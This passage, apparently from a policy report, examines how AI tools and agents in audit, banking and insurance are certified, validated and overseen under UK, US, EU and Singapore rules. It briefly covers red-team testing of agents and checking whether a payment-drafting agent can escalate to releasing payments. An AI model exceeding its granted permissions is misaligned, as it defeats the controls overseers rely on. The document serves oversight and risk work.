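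- **Information distortion:** meaning changes along the way even though every component does its job. Board minutes record that a customer will be owed £2 million if a product fails its trial. The first summary mentions a possible refund if the trial fails. A summary of that summary mentions only the trial. Each is a fair way to shorten the text before it, but the auditor never learns of the £2 million.
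- **Interface faults:** components misunderstand each other. One gives amounts in thousands of pounds and the next reads them as pounds.

An agent's goal can drift. A model can hold only so much text at once, so the system may repeatedly compress the auditor's original request until the agent is working towards something slightly different.

The remedies differ too. A rule that every amount must carry its unit would prevent the fault with thousands of pounds, but no such rule would catch the missing refund, because each summary is valid by itself. Someone has to compare the final output with the original minutes to find that error. The FRC recommends early review, removing unnecessary steps, and keeping a record of the goal and the main intermediate results. If a firm tests only the separate components, they could all pass even though the tool as a whole loses information.

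### How a firm certifies a tool

UK quality standards require audit firms to have a system that gives reasonable assurance that they follow professional standards, so firms often certify their tools. Under the FRC guidance, they certify a tool for a particular use. A model approved for summarising minutes would need another certification before it could select contracts for testing. The firm decides how broadly to define a use. A broad definition means fewer certifications, but each may take more work.

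The process has up to six parts:

1. Staff check the tool's inputs, such as prewritten prompts and the sources it consults. They usually can't check the data that a supplier used to train the model.
2. They check the design, including how the components fit together and, where possible, how each one works.
3. They test the outputs on ordinary cases, unusual cases, a wide variety of cases, and cases that probe known weaknesses such as overconfidence.
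4. The firm may release the tool to a few audit teams before it completes the certification. These teams often carry out the usual procedure in full as well.
5. Once the tool is in use, the firm may monitor the quality of its outputs and look for patterns in its failures.
6. The firm may recertify the tool after an update that materially changes its performance, a new use, a performance problem, a change in standards or a set period of time.

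Output tests matter especially for AI tools because firms often can't inspect the model or its training data, but a small test is weak evidence. If a tool makes no mistakes in 20 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 cases without a mistake, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. These figures apply only if the test cases resemble the clients' documents.

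A limited release can provide evidence that a laboratory test can't, because a team that carries out the usual procedure alongside the tool can find errors the tool missed in a real client's records. The team loses that comparison once it relies on the tool alone.

Recertification is difficult in practice because a supplier may update its model often, and a firm can't tell whether an update has materially changed performance until it tests the new version. The firm could run a fixed set of test cases after every update. It would have to hide those cases from the people who write the prompts, who might otherwise improve the tool's results on the test without improving it anywhere else.

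### Tolerance depends on review and reliance

A tool does not have to be perfect to pass. The FRC links the tolerance for deficient outputs to how closely people will review them and how far the audit will rely on them. The FRC gives no formula, but a simple one shows the connection:

share of outputs that mislead the audit = share that are deficient × share of those that the reviewer misses × share of those that other audit work also misses

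Suppose a firm will accept 1% of outputs misleading the audit. The table shows how often the tool could then be wrong.

| Deficient outputs the reviewer catches | Remaining ones that other audit work catches | Highest acceptable rate of deficient outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 31% | 50% | 2.9% |
| None | 50% | 2% |
| None | None | 1% |

The 31% is the share of rule-based errors that people caught in Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures. If a firm's reviewers did no better, the firm could tolerate only slightly more tool errors than it could without review. If it assumed, without measuring, that they caught 80%, it could certify a tool with more than three times the acceptable error rate. The formula also assumes that the checks fail independently, but an ambiguous clause may well lead both the tool and the reviewer to make a mistake.

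The FRC also lets firms tolerate more deficient outputs if the audit is still better overall. Suppose an ordinary sample finds a material misstatement 60% of the time. A new tool finds it 90% of the time when it works, but it fails completely in one audit out of ten. Overall it finds the misstatement 81% of the time, so a firm that rejected the tool because of its failures would do worse audits.

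This reasoning is sound for a single audit, but it leaves out correlated error. If one shared fault causes the failures, misstatements could go undetected at many companies in the same year. In April, EY (2026) announced a global roll-out of agentic AI to support 160,000 audit engagements. At that scale, a firm should also consider the worst year it could have, and use a different method on some audits so that a shared fault might be detected.

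### Board minutes: the auditor still reads them

The FRC applies these ideas to two imaginary tools. One summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, which auditors read to learn where the accounts might be wrong. It divides the minutes into labelled sections, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the results. It is prompted to cite the section behind each point and include anything that might be relevant.

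The auditor must then read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The imaginary firm can therefore accept some deficiencies when it certifies the tool, and the FRC notes that the tolerance would be lower if auditors did not have to read the minutes. The firm considered whether a more complex system could make the reading unnecessary, but it was unsure that current models would be consistent enough and judged that keeping the human review would be more efficient.

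The tool may save little time, since somebody still reads the full minutes. It mainly helps by pointing readers to the passages that matter and to themes they might miss. But busy staff may read a fluent summary and only skim the minutes. The firm would then be using the tool in a way that its certification does not cover, even though the tool itself had not changed. The firm could test for this by removing an important item from a few summaries and counting how many auditors notice.

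### Contract analysis: nobody reads the ones left out

The other tool helps auditors check revenue. Contracts can contain terms, such as refunds and bonuses, that affect when a company may record a sale. Auditors usually test a sample of contracts, and the tool is designed to pick the ones most likely to cause a misstatement. A model extracts the relevant terms from every contract and evaluates those that need interpretation. Ordinary code then adds up a risk score, and the auditor tests each contract that scores above a threshold.

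By default, nobody checks how the tool classified each contract. The auditor checks whether the overall results fit what the team knows about the company, and decides any question the tool escalates. The tool therefore has much more autonomy than the one that summarises minutes, although people designed its whole workflow.

The firm works out how reliably the tool must select risky contracts by considering how much assurance it needs about revenue, how much its other procedures provide, and how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts. It then sets the selection threshold, where a lower threshold sends more contracts to the auditor and misses fewer risky ones.

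A small mistake by the model can keep a contract from being tested. Suppose a refund clause scores three points, a long contract term scores two, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above four. A contract with both features scores five. If the model misses the refund clause, the contract scores two and the auditor doesn't test it.

Suppose also that a company has 1,000 contracts and has recorded revenue wrongly on 50 of them. The tool selects 100 contracts, and the auditor finds errors in 35 of them. The auditor may be impressed, but the other 15 errors are among the 900 contracts that nobody tested. For the same reason, Starling's reviewers did not see the people missing from its name search. The FRC tells auditors to stay alert for signs of risk in the unselected contracts, but signs found in the selected ones are only indirect evidence about the rest. A firm could instead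 test ten randomly chosen low-scoring contracts on each of 50 audits. If the other clients were similar, those 500 contracts would include about eight errors that the tool had missed.

The FRC argues that performance in certification tests is a good proxy for performance in use, because no contract-by-contract human review alters the results. That holds only when the client's contracts resemble those in the tests. The FRC's imaginary firm tests the model on contracts from different sectors and with different terminology, which helps. It also uses deliberately ambiguous contracts to check whether the model escalates them, which the APEX benchmark did not test, but an escalation rule of this kind will not catch a clause that the model misreads with confidence.

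### Is the guidance too flexible?

The FRC sets no maximum error rate, minimum number of test cases or required amount of human review. It leaves these choices to each firm's professional judgement, and each firm certifies its own tools. Two firms could therefore test the same tool for the same use, get the same results and reach opposite decisions, and both could say they had followed the guidance.

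There is a good case against one numerical limit for every tool. A limit strict enough for the contract tool would be needlessly strict for a summary that an auditor checks against the minutes. Many outputs are also hard to classify as right or wrong. A summary can mention a lawsuit but underplay it, and one such fault may matter more than ten small omissions. A fixed limit might also go out of date quickly as models improve.

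The regulator also relies on accountability. It says that the guidance codifies good practice and does not respond to known failures, and that the human auditor is always accountable for the audit. Audit firms have a strong reason to avoid a public failure, but a missed misstatement may come to light years later or never, while a firm that approves a tool can start saving staff time at once. Accountability after the event is therefore a weak check on a firm that certifies its own tool too optimistically.

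Most of the profession's published criticism concerns other gaps. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) collects responses from members of the institute, which represents chartered accountants, and from the wider profession. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, found the three risks a useful starting point but was disappointed by how little there was on automation bias and on what firms should ask their software suppliers. The FRC mentions automation bias in several places, but always briefly. Clark's point about suppliers is more serious. He says most AI in audit now comes as a feature of an existing product. A firm may therefore get one in an update without having decided to buy an AI tool.

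Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics, said that smaller firms lack the specialist teams that the guidance assumes. These firms have to rely on their suppliers, so their certification of a tool could amount to little more than accepting the supplier's description of it. The FRC has since opened a sandbox where firms can explore with the regulator how auditing standards apply to new tools. Firms of all sizes can apply, according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC opens AI sandbox in push to modernise UK audit*.

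Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who sat on the FRC's working group, defended the lack of a perfect standard, saying that nobody can guarantee the right output every time because the possible inputs vary too much. He is right, but a firm could still write down, before the final tests, the error rate it will accept for this use, how many cases it will test and what share of errors it expects reviewers to catch. It would remain free to choose a different tolerance for each tool, and an inspector could later see whether it had moved the limit to let a tool pass.

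### What the six largest firms did

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certified their automated audit tools. Most of the tools were conventional data analysis programs. Some firms had begun to use machine learning to find unusual transactions, but generative AI was limited to aids such as chatbots. The firms gave their answers in the second quarter of 2024, so their practice may have improved since.

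All six firms tested tools before releasing them, but none formally measured how its tools affected the quality of audits. They mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences, and those counts don't measure how well a tool detects errors.

Recertification usually followed a change to the tool, and the firms generally relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change required it. Two firms asked owners to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed. One required recertification at least every three years. That interval may suit a stable program that adds up journal entries, but it is long for a tool built on a supplier's language model.

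The review also found gaps in what the certifications covered:

- Most firms used the same process for every centrally certified tool, whatever its risk.
- Only two recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions in the certification templates. Others put them in training and guidance material.
- Some exempted tools that only a small number of teams used, and left those teams to assess them.
- At some firms, certain older tools had never gone through formal certification.

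The firms accepted that AI brought risks their existing processes might not address, and they were planning changes, which the FRC urged them to make as soon as possible. The 2026 guidance states that monitoring may provide valuable information, which is mild language given that none of the six firms had measured the effect on quality.

Firms may also share tools or their results with clients. According to Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, the FRC issued guidance on this in November 2026. The FRC is concerned that giving management such insights can compromise the auditor's independence. Sharing can also weaken the check itself. If a company runs the auditor's tool on its own books and corrects everything the tool flags, only errors the tool can't find will remain, so the auditor would learn almost nothing from running the same tool and getting a clean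 result.

### Benchmarks for finding errors

Public tests of AI on audit work are a poor guide to what current tools can do. *AuditBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined real financial tables with invented transactions and tested language models in five stages. The models could identify errors in financial statements when they had the transaction history, but they had much more trouble explaining the errors, citing the relevant accounting standards, correcting the statements and completing a whole audit.

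These results came out in early 2025, so the models are now several generations old. Today's models would probably do better, but it is still useful for tests to separate finding an error from explaining it. An auditor who finds an unexpected figure has to work out why it is wrong and how large the effect is, then persuade the company to correct it. A firm that certified a tool only on how many errors it flagged would leave most of that work untested.

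The APEX results from July 2026 are more recent, but they cover preparing accounts rather than auditing them. When the best models scored low, it was mostly because they reasoned badly about information they already had. This is a reason to test an audit agent's conclusions as well as its ability to find documents. Neither benchmark can replace certification, because a firm's tool also includes the firm's own prompts, sources and review steps.

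### The American position

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of US public companies, has moved more slowly on AI than the FRC. In May 2026 it planned a research project on whether the growing use of technology by auditors and companies required it to act, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026). That month, Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that dozens of comment letters had urged the board to put AI and private equity's role in accounting firms at the top of its agenda. The board's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood's *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026).

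The PCAOB's new standard, QC 1000, covers a firm's system of quality control in general and takes effect on 15 December 2026. The board adopted amendments to it in September and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved them in November, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

The profession has issued more detailed advice on AI. The American Institute of CPAs published a practice aid in October, which Bacudo (2026) describes in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*. The aid covers AI in both the client's financial reporting and the audit, and advises auditors to find out early how much the client relies on AI. An auditor who knows which model the client used to prepare the accounts can avoid checking them with the same one.

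Inspections may change more than the rules do. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports that an advisory council to the board is considering how to centre inspections on firms' quality control systems. UK firms keep the certification records for widely used tools centrally rather than in individual audit files. If American firms do the same, an inspector reading one audit file could see that the team used an approved tool but not how the firm tested it. An inspector who starts with the firm's quality system could ask for the test cases, the error rate the firm accepted and the results since release.

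## Who certifies an autonomy setting

Most regulated firms that use AI agents, like audit firms, decide for themselves whether a tool is good enough. Bank regulators in the United States don't approve an agent's autonomy setting before it starts work, and EU law mostly leaves the assessment to the company that built the system. Outside bodies sell certificates, but these cover a company's procedures or a supplier's product rather than the setting a particular firm has chosen. If the agent makes a costly mistake, the firm that used it usually bears the loss.

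### The American guidance that leaves agents out

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that American banks checked their statistical models against for 15 years. In April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

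The new guidance also defines a model more narrowly. The definition covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and leaves out software that only follows fixed rules. A statistical model that scores payments for fraud is covered, but an agent that clears sanctions alerts isn't, and a fixed filter like the one that made Starling compare its customers with only 39 names probably isn't either. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the old guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

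The exclusion is defensible because the 2011 guidance suited models that turn the same inputs into the same number every time. Banks that applied it literally to a language model would have produced a lot of paperwork of doubtful value. But the agencies removed the old standard for these tools before they had a new one. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) supports the removal and says the risk lies in the lack of a replacement.

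A replacement was supposed to begin with a public request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised this request "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there is no sign that the agencies have issued it since.

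### What independent validation involves

Validation checks whether a model works as expected and where it fails. The guidance says it generally happens before a bank first uses the model. Validators need to offer what the agencies call "effective challenge". This requires them to know the subject, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get something changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious fault but can't delay the launch lacks that standing.

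A validator reviewing a system that clears sanctions alerts, for example, first examines its design and might ask why it uses a language model to compare dates of birth when ordinary code can do so without error. The validator then compares the system's decisions with the right answers, using test customers whose true identity the bank knows. Someone has to keep checking after launch because both the customers and the sanctions lists change.

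An independent certifier helps because developers tend to test for faults they have already thought of. Huyut found the faulty dates of birth in the sanctions experiment only after the analysis, although two affected customers had appeared in the pilot. An outsider with no stake in the schedule might have asked about those customers at that point.

The agencies now give banks much less guidance on how to secure this independence. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 version suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews and required a review of each model at least once a year. The new version sets no timetable, and the agencies now hold that a validation's quality depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisation chart.

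That is true, since a separate department can approve a model without proper scrutiny as easily as its developers can. But an examiner can find out in an afternoon whom the validators report to and what earns them a bonus. Judging whether their work was rigorous takes far longer and requires some of the validators' expertise. By relying on rigour alone, the agencies have dropped the part of the test that was easy to check.

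Banks that buy a model often can't see its code or training data, but the guidance still expects them to understand its design and monitor its results. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it no longer advises banks to have a contingency plan for losing a supplier. The agencies are also revising their broader guidance on suppliers, and in November 2026 they extended the public comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

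A bank could voluntarily apply all of this to an agent, and probably should, but the validator would have to test the agent's permissions as well as its answers. A conventional model produces a number that somebody then acts on, whereas an agent can act on its own conclusion. The validator could check, for example, whether an agent that is only allowed to draft payments can find a way to release one.

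### What still binds a bank

The April guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, even for the models it covers. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the general legal standard for banks. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that generative and agentic tools remain subject to the ordinary expectations for managing risk. Sanctions law, consumer law and accounting rules apply in full whether a clerk or an agent did the work.

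Those ordinary expectations have also weakened. In September 2026, Arnold & Porter (2026) described new OCC and FDIC rules under which breaching the agencies' safety and soundness guidelines no longer counts as breaking the law. Examiners can still make informal "supervisory observations" about lesser weaknesses, but banks don't have to correct those weaknesses or tell their boards about them, and examiners may not formally track whether anything changed.

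If an examiner notices that staff approve an agent's payments in two seconds each, but nothing has gone wrong yet, the finding could end up as an observation the bank is free to ignore. The bank's strongest legal reason to fix the problem would come after a bad payment had broken some other rule. This is a poor arrangement for processes in which serious errors are rare and stay hidden for years, as they did at Starling.

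Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, including how banks organise human review and whether they can shut a system down. The agencies were then gathering facts and had not required any particular practice. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for its own examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

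In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that addresses agents. Following a recent executive order, it calls AI "super intelligence", but the term also covers ordinary AI systems. Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This approach is right, and it fits the distinction between autonomy and access to tools that Feng and colleagues draw in their work on autonomy levels.

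The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens. A person "on the loop" monitors the agent and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. If an agent pays 600 invoices an hour, a supervisor has six seconds to notice a bad one, so watching the screen doesn't meet this standard unless software holds back the unusual payments.

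Under the framework, banks may document, before launch and after any material change, what an agent is for, which systems it can reach, what it may do and when a person must review its work. This record would be close to a written autonomy setting. But almost every sentence in the framework uses "may" or "could", and the OCC says the framework creates no expectations for banks. It helps examiners ask good questions but leaves each bank to decide which answers are acceptable.

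### The EU requires a person in some decisions

The European Union (2024) has taken a more direct approach in its anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027. Article 76(5) lets banks and other covered firms use automated processes and AI, but certain decisions must be subject to "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". The decisions are:

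- entering into, refusing or maintaining a business relationship with a customer;
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody who isn't a regular customer;
- increasing or reducing the checks that the firm makes on a customer.

The American laws on health insurance require a clinician only when an insurer refuses or cuts back care. Article 76(5) covers accepting a customer as well as refusing one, so a bank can't satisfy it just by sending every proposed refusal to a person. This broader scope makes sense for money laundering, because accepting the wrong customer is the error the law exists to prevent.

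It is less clear whether clearing a sanctions alert counts as one of these decisions. An analyst who clears an alert has found only that the customer and the listed person are different people. On that reading, the decision comes later, when the bank opens the account, so a bank could let an agent clear alerts alone and have a member of staff approve the new customer.

Often, though, there is no step between clearing an alert and accepting the customer. If the account opens automatically once no alert is outstanding, clearing the alert is in effect the decision to accept. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score at SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relied heavily on the score. That case concerned a different law, but a court could well apply the same reasoning when an agent clears an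 alert and nobody questions it afterwards.

The answer may also depend on the type of alert. Clearing an alert about an existing customer leaves the account open, which looks like a decision to maintain the relationship. An alert about a payment by an existing customer seems to fall outside the list, because that payment isn't an occasional transaction. A bank that wants one policy for all alerts would do best to assume customer alerts are covered.

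The experts at TikTok Pay took about 12 minutes over each case. At that speed, a full human review of 2,000 cleared alerts a day would take 400 hours, or about 50 people working full time. A bank that had to do this would keep very little of the saving from its agent, so it would be tempted to find a quicker kind of review and call it meaningful.

European data protection authorities have dealt with the same problem under an older rule on automated decisions. According to DLA Piper, they insist that the person involved have the authority and competence to change the outcome. An employee who signs a batch of clearances without opening any of them, as Cigna's doctors did with refusals, would not meet that standard. It is less clear whether an employee who spends 30 seconds reading the agent's summary would.

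Customers also get the right to an explanation and can challenge the result, as Huyut notes. Those rights help people whom the bank wrongly turned away, but they don't help find sanctioned people whom the agent wrongly cleared, because those people have no reason to complain.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to AI more generally and has its strictest requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses, which include rather little back-office work.

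| Back-office use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Coding invoices, closing the books, testing accounts in an audit | No |
| Sanctions screening and payment approval at a private bank | Not listed |
| Deciding whether someone gets a public benefit, or has to pay it back | Yes |
| Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Yes, except for detecting financial fraud |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
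| Paying or refusing a claim on a private insurance policy | Apparently not |

Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, points to the credit category and its exception for fraud detection. The last row of the table is the odd one, because an insurer's model for pricing a health policy is high-risk but the category doesn't mention claims. A wrongly refused claim can harm a patient more than a slightly high premium, though data protection law may still protect that patient.

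The Act would cover an AI agent that did the work of MiDAS, Michigan's fraud software, since a public authority would be using it to reclaim benefits. It might not have covered MiDAS itself, because the Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, as MiDAS did. American bank guidance similarly excludes simple rule-based software. Both exclusions make sense in documents about AI or models, but the harm in Michigan came from giving software the power to accuse people and collect money from them, and an agency can give that power to very simple software.

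For all the uses marked "yes" in the table, the provider assesses its own system. Although these uses are classed as high-risk, no official has to test the system before it is used. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, so a bank that builds a credit agent for its own use is its own provider. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and adds the CE mark. The Act also provides for outside assessors, called notified bodies, but mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval.

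The Act usefully requires a new self-assessment after a substantial modification. The firm using the system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. Public bodies, and firms using AI for credit decisions or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they first use the system.

The obligations for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, with a later date in 2028 for other high-risk systems. A European bank will therefore have to comply with Article 76(5) about five months before the AI Act's requirements for its credit models take effect.

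### Singapore covers agents from the start

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, took the opposite course from the American agencies. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover conventional models, generative AI and agents together. Under the proposal, a financial firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Rating reliance makes sense because the same model matters more when nobody checks its output.

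A separate government body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. This one is voluntary and applies to all industries. It advises firms to limit what an agent can access, to require human approval at significant points such as irreversible actions, and to check over time whether that approval is still effective. Most laws that require human review do not require this last check. Under both documents, the firm still approves its own setting.

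### What an outside certificate covers

A firm can pay an independent certification body to inspect how it manages AI. The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard. The standard covers a firm's management system for AI, meaning its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits.

A bank can learn from the certificate that a supplier has an orderly way of finding and handling problems, but not how often the supplier's agent misreads an invoice, because the standard has no pass mark for accuracy. Two companies with equally good procedures could both hold the certificate while selling agents with error rates of 1% and 10%.

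AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Auditors examine the controls around a particular agent, and testers try to make it fail, for example by getting it to leak data or invent facts. The tests are repeated at least quarterly, which suits products that change often. The company that wants the certificate, usually the agent's supplier, pays for it.

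A firm's own use of an agent can be very different from what the testers saw. For example, a bank might take a certified agent that drafts payments reliably, connect it to an old supplier file full of duplicate records, write its own instructions and give the agent permission to release up to £50,000. The certificate would still be genuine, but nobody would have tested this combination, which could lose money.

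Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body would evaluate the developer's evidence that the agent is safe at that level. For the firm that bought the office chairs, a certificate might allow the agent to work at level 4 in one named accounting system. A new model or an additional tool would require a new certificate.

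An agent's maximum autonomy level in a particular environment is the right thing to certify, but doing so is difficult in practice. Every firm has a slightly different environment, so a certifier would either have to inspect thousands of them or define environments so broadly that the certificate told a firm little about its own. Suppliers also update their models faster than an outside body is likely to certify them. For invoice work, a usable certificate would need a separate level for each type of action, because the same agent might safely capture invoices alone but should wait for approval before paying them.

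| Assessment | What it covers | Who carries it out | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation inside a bank | A model in the bank's own use | Staff or consultants independent of the developers | The bank |
| AI Act assessment for the uses marked "yes" above | A system and its intended purpose | The provider | The provider |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | A certification body | The company |
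| AIUC-1 | A particular agent as a product | Outside auditors and testers | Usually the supplier |
| Autonomy certificate (proposed) | An agent in a given environment, up to a maximum level | An outside body | Probably the developer |

Every row of the table has the same weakness, shown in the last column: whoever wants the approval pays for it, directly or through a salary. If one certifier fails 30% of applicants and a competitor fails 5%, suppliers have a reason to choose the competitor. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid for their ratings and could choose who rated them.

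A certificate can still be useful when the applicant pays for it. Companies pay their own auditors, and audits still find errors. The conflict of interest is easier to manage if somebody other than the applicant chooses the certifier, or if the certifier has to publish its test cases and failure rates. Banks that use the same supplier could commission one test together and share the cost. They would also have better test material than the supplier, since they know which invoices and names have caused trouble before.

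### Who pays when the setting was wrong

A certificate doesn't transfer a firm's legal duties to the certifier. When Bank of Scotland opened an account for a sanctioned person, the Treasury penalised the bank, although part of the fault was in a name search. The Treasury would presumably have done the same if a certified agent had cleared the customer. A certificate could help the bank show that it had taken care, which may reduce a penalty, but a regulator would also want to know whether the certificate covered that use.

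Recovering the money from the supplier can be difficult because, according to the American Banker article, suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a bank that pays $300,000 a year for an agent could recover at most 6% of its loss if the agent sent $5 million to the wrong account. The supplier therefore has little reason to warn customers against a setting that is too loose. The article gives no survey of contracts, and some banks have surely negotiated better terms, so a firm should find out its own cap before it sets a payment limit.

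Insurance may not fill the gap. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, according to the same article. The clauses are optional, so firms need to check their own policies. But general liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, so a misdirected payment or a misstated account would more likely fall under a policy for professional errors or crime. Those policies may have their own wording about AI or not mention it.

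An insurer that covers agents would be worth considering as a certifier. It would have a better reason to test carefully than a certifier paid a fee, because it would lose money if it approved a bad agent. It could also set a premium for each autonomy setting, so a finance director could see how much more the insurance costs without an approval step.

But an insurer cares about losses that lead to a claim on the policy, such as a wrongly paid invoice. If a health insurer's agent wrongly refuses a patient's treatment and the patient gives up, there is no claim, and the insurer that certified the agent records no more loss than if the refusal had been right. Michigan's software would have looked quite safe on this measure for at least its first year, when most of the people it accused hadn't appealed or sued. An insurer's approval is therefore worth much less when a mistake harms a customer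 than when it harms the firm itself.

Someone inside the firm also has to be responsible for the setting. The American Banker article ends with the question of whether a bank could immediately name the person, rather than the committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes. At Citibank, three people approved the Revlon payment, and each could rely on the other two. Naming one person is a modest safeguard, but otherwise it is unclear who should notice that a setting has become too loose, or who has the authority to tighten it.

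### A schedule for loosening oversight

Under most of these approvals, a firm fixes a setting once and reviews it when the system changes. In a medical pilot in Utah, the amount of human review instead falls as the agent treats more patients. The state-approved pilot began on 5 October, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

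Oversight loosens in stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

A state government, rather than a company with a product to sell, approved one agent for one narrow use, with a defined amount of human review at each stage. This is closer to an autonomy certificate than anything a finance department can buy. Back-office regulators could do something similar for a few uses where mistakes harm the public, such as reclaiming benefits. Doing it for every invoice process would be impractical and a waste of their time.

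Firms can borrow the schedule without a regulator, but they need to set its numbers carefully. A hundred prescriptions without a mistake would still be consistent with an error rate of almost 3%. That may be tolerable for acne creams, where a patient with a rash will probably complain and can stop the treatment. Sanctions screening gives no such feedback. If one cleared alert in 10,000 is a miss, a reviewer who examines all of the first 500 has only about a 5% chance of seeing one. The agent would almost certainly move to weekly sampling with the fault uncorrected.

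A count of cases also doesn't measure how well the agent handled them. Before starting, a firm that copies the schedule should write down how many errors of each kind would stop the agent from moving to the next stage and how many would return it to an earlier one. It should restart the count after a new model, a new tool or a change in the kind of case, because results on the first 500 invoices from familiar suppliers are poor evidence of how the agent will handle one from a foreign supplier. The person who decides whether the agent has passed shouldn't have a budget that depends on needing fewer reviewers.

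## Setting autonomy by the risk of the process

A firm that approves its own autonomy setting can choose it by estimating what an error costs, how often the agent makes one and how much a person's review would help. With a short calculation, the firm can then work out which cases are worth reviewing and how much testing would justify leaving the rest to the agent. The calculation is least reliable when an error harms someone other than the firm.

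### Eight cases compared

AI models made the errors in the first two cases below, both of which were tests. In the other six, the errors came from conventional software, people or both.

| Case | Direction of the error | Loss | Reversible? | Time to discovery | Correlated? | Who bore the harm | Checks that failed or worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AccountingBench | Balances wrong by over 15% | About $500,000 misstated | Yes, while the books are open | Built up over a year | Yes, through carried-over balances | Nobody (a test) | The models' own corrections failed; an accountant's books showed the error |
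| APEX law firm | Profit too low | $23,500 misstated | Yes, with one entry | The agent never found it | Yes, both records left out the same payments | Nobody (fictional firm) | Matching two balances failed |
| Starling | Misses | Part of a £29 million fine | Partly; money may already have left | Five and a half years | Yes, across 3,049 names | The public, and the bank through its fine | Nobody tested the search; a look at alert numbers worked |
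| Bank of Scotland | Miss | £76,000 paid in; £160,000 penalty | Partly | 17 days after the first alert | No, separate errors | The public, and the bank through its penalty | The name search and a reviewer failed; a second list raised the alert |
| Michigan | False findings of fraud | Over $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | The money, but not the hardship | Judges noticed within seven months; the agency stopped after 22 | Yes, through shared rules | Claimants | Staff used the software's rules; appeals worked one case at a time |
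| Cigna | Refusals without opening the file | Unknown in total | On appeal | Seven months for one patient | Possibly, since one list drove them | Patients | Batch signatures failed; an outside reviewer worked |
| Revlon | Overpayment | About $894 million sent | Half quickly, the rest after two years | The next day | One payment, but three people shared the mistake | Citibank | Three approvals failed |
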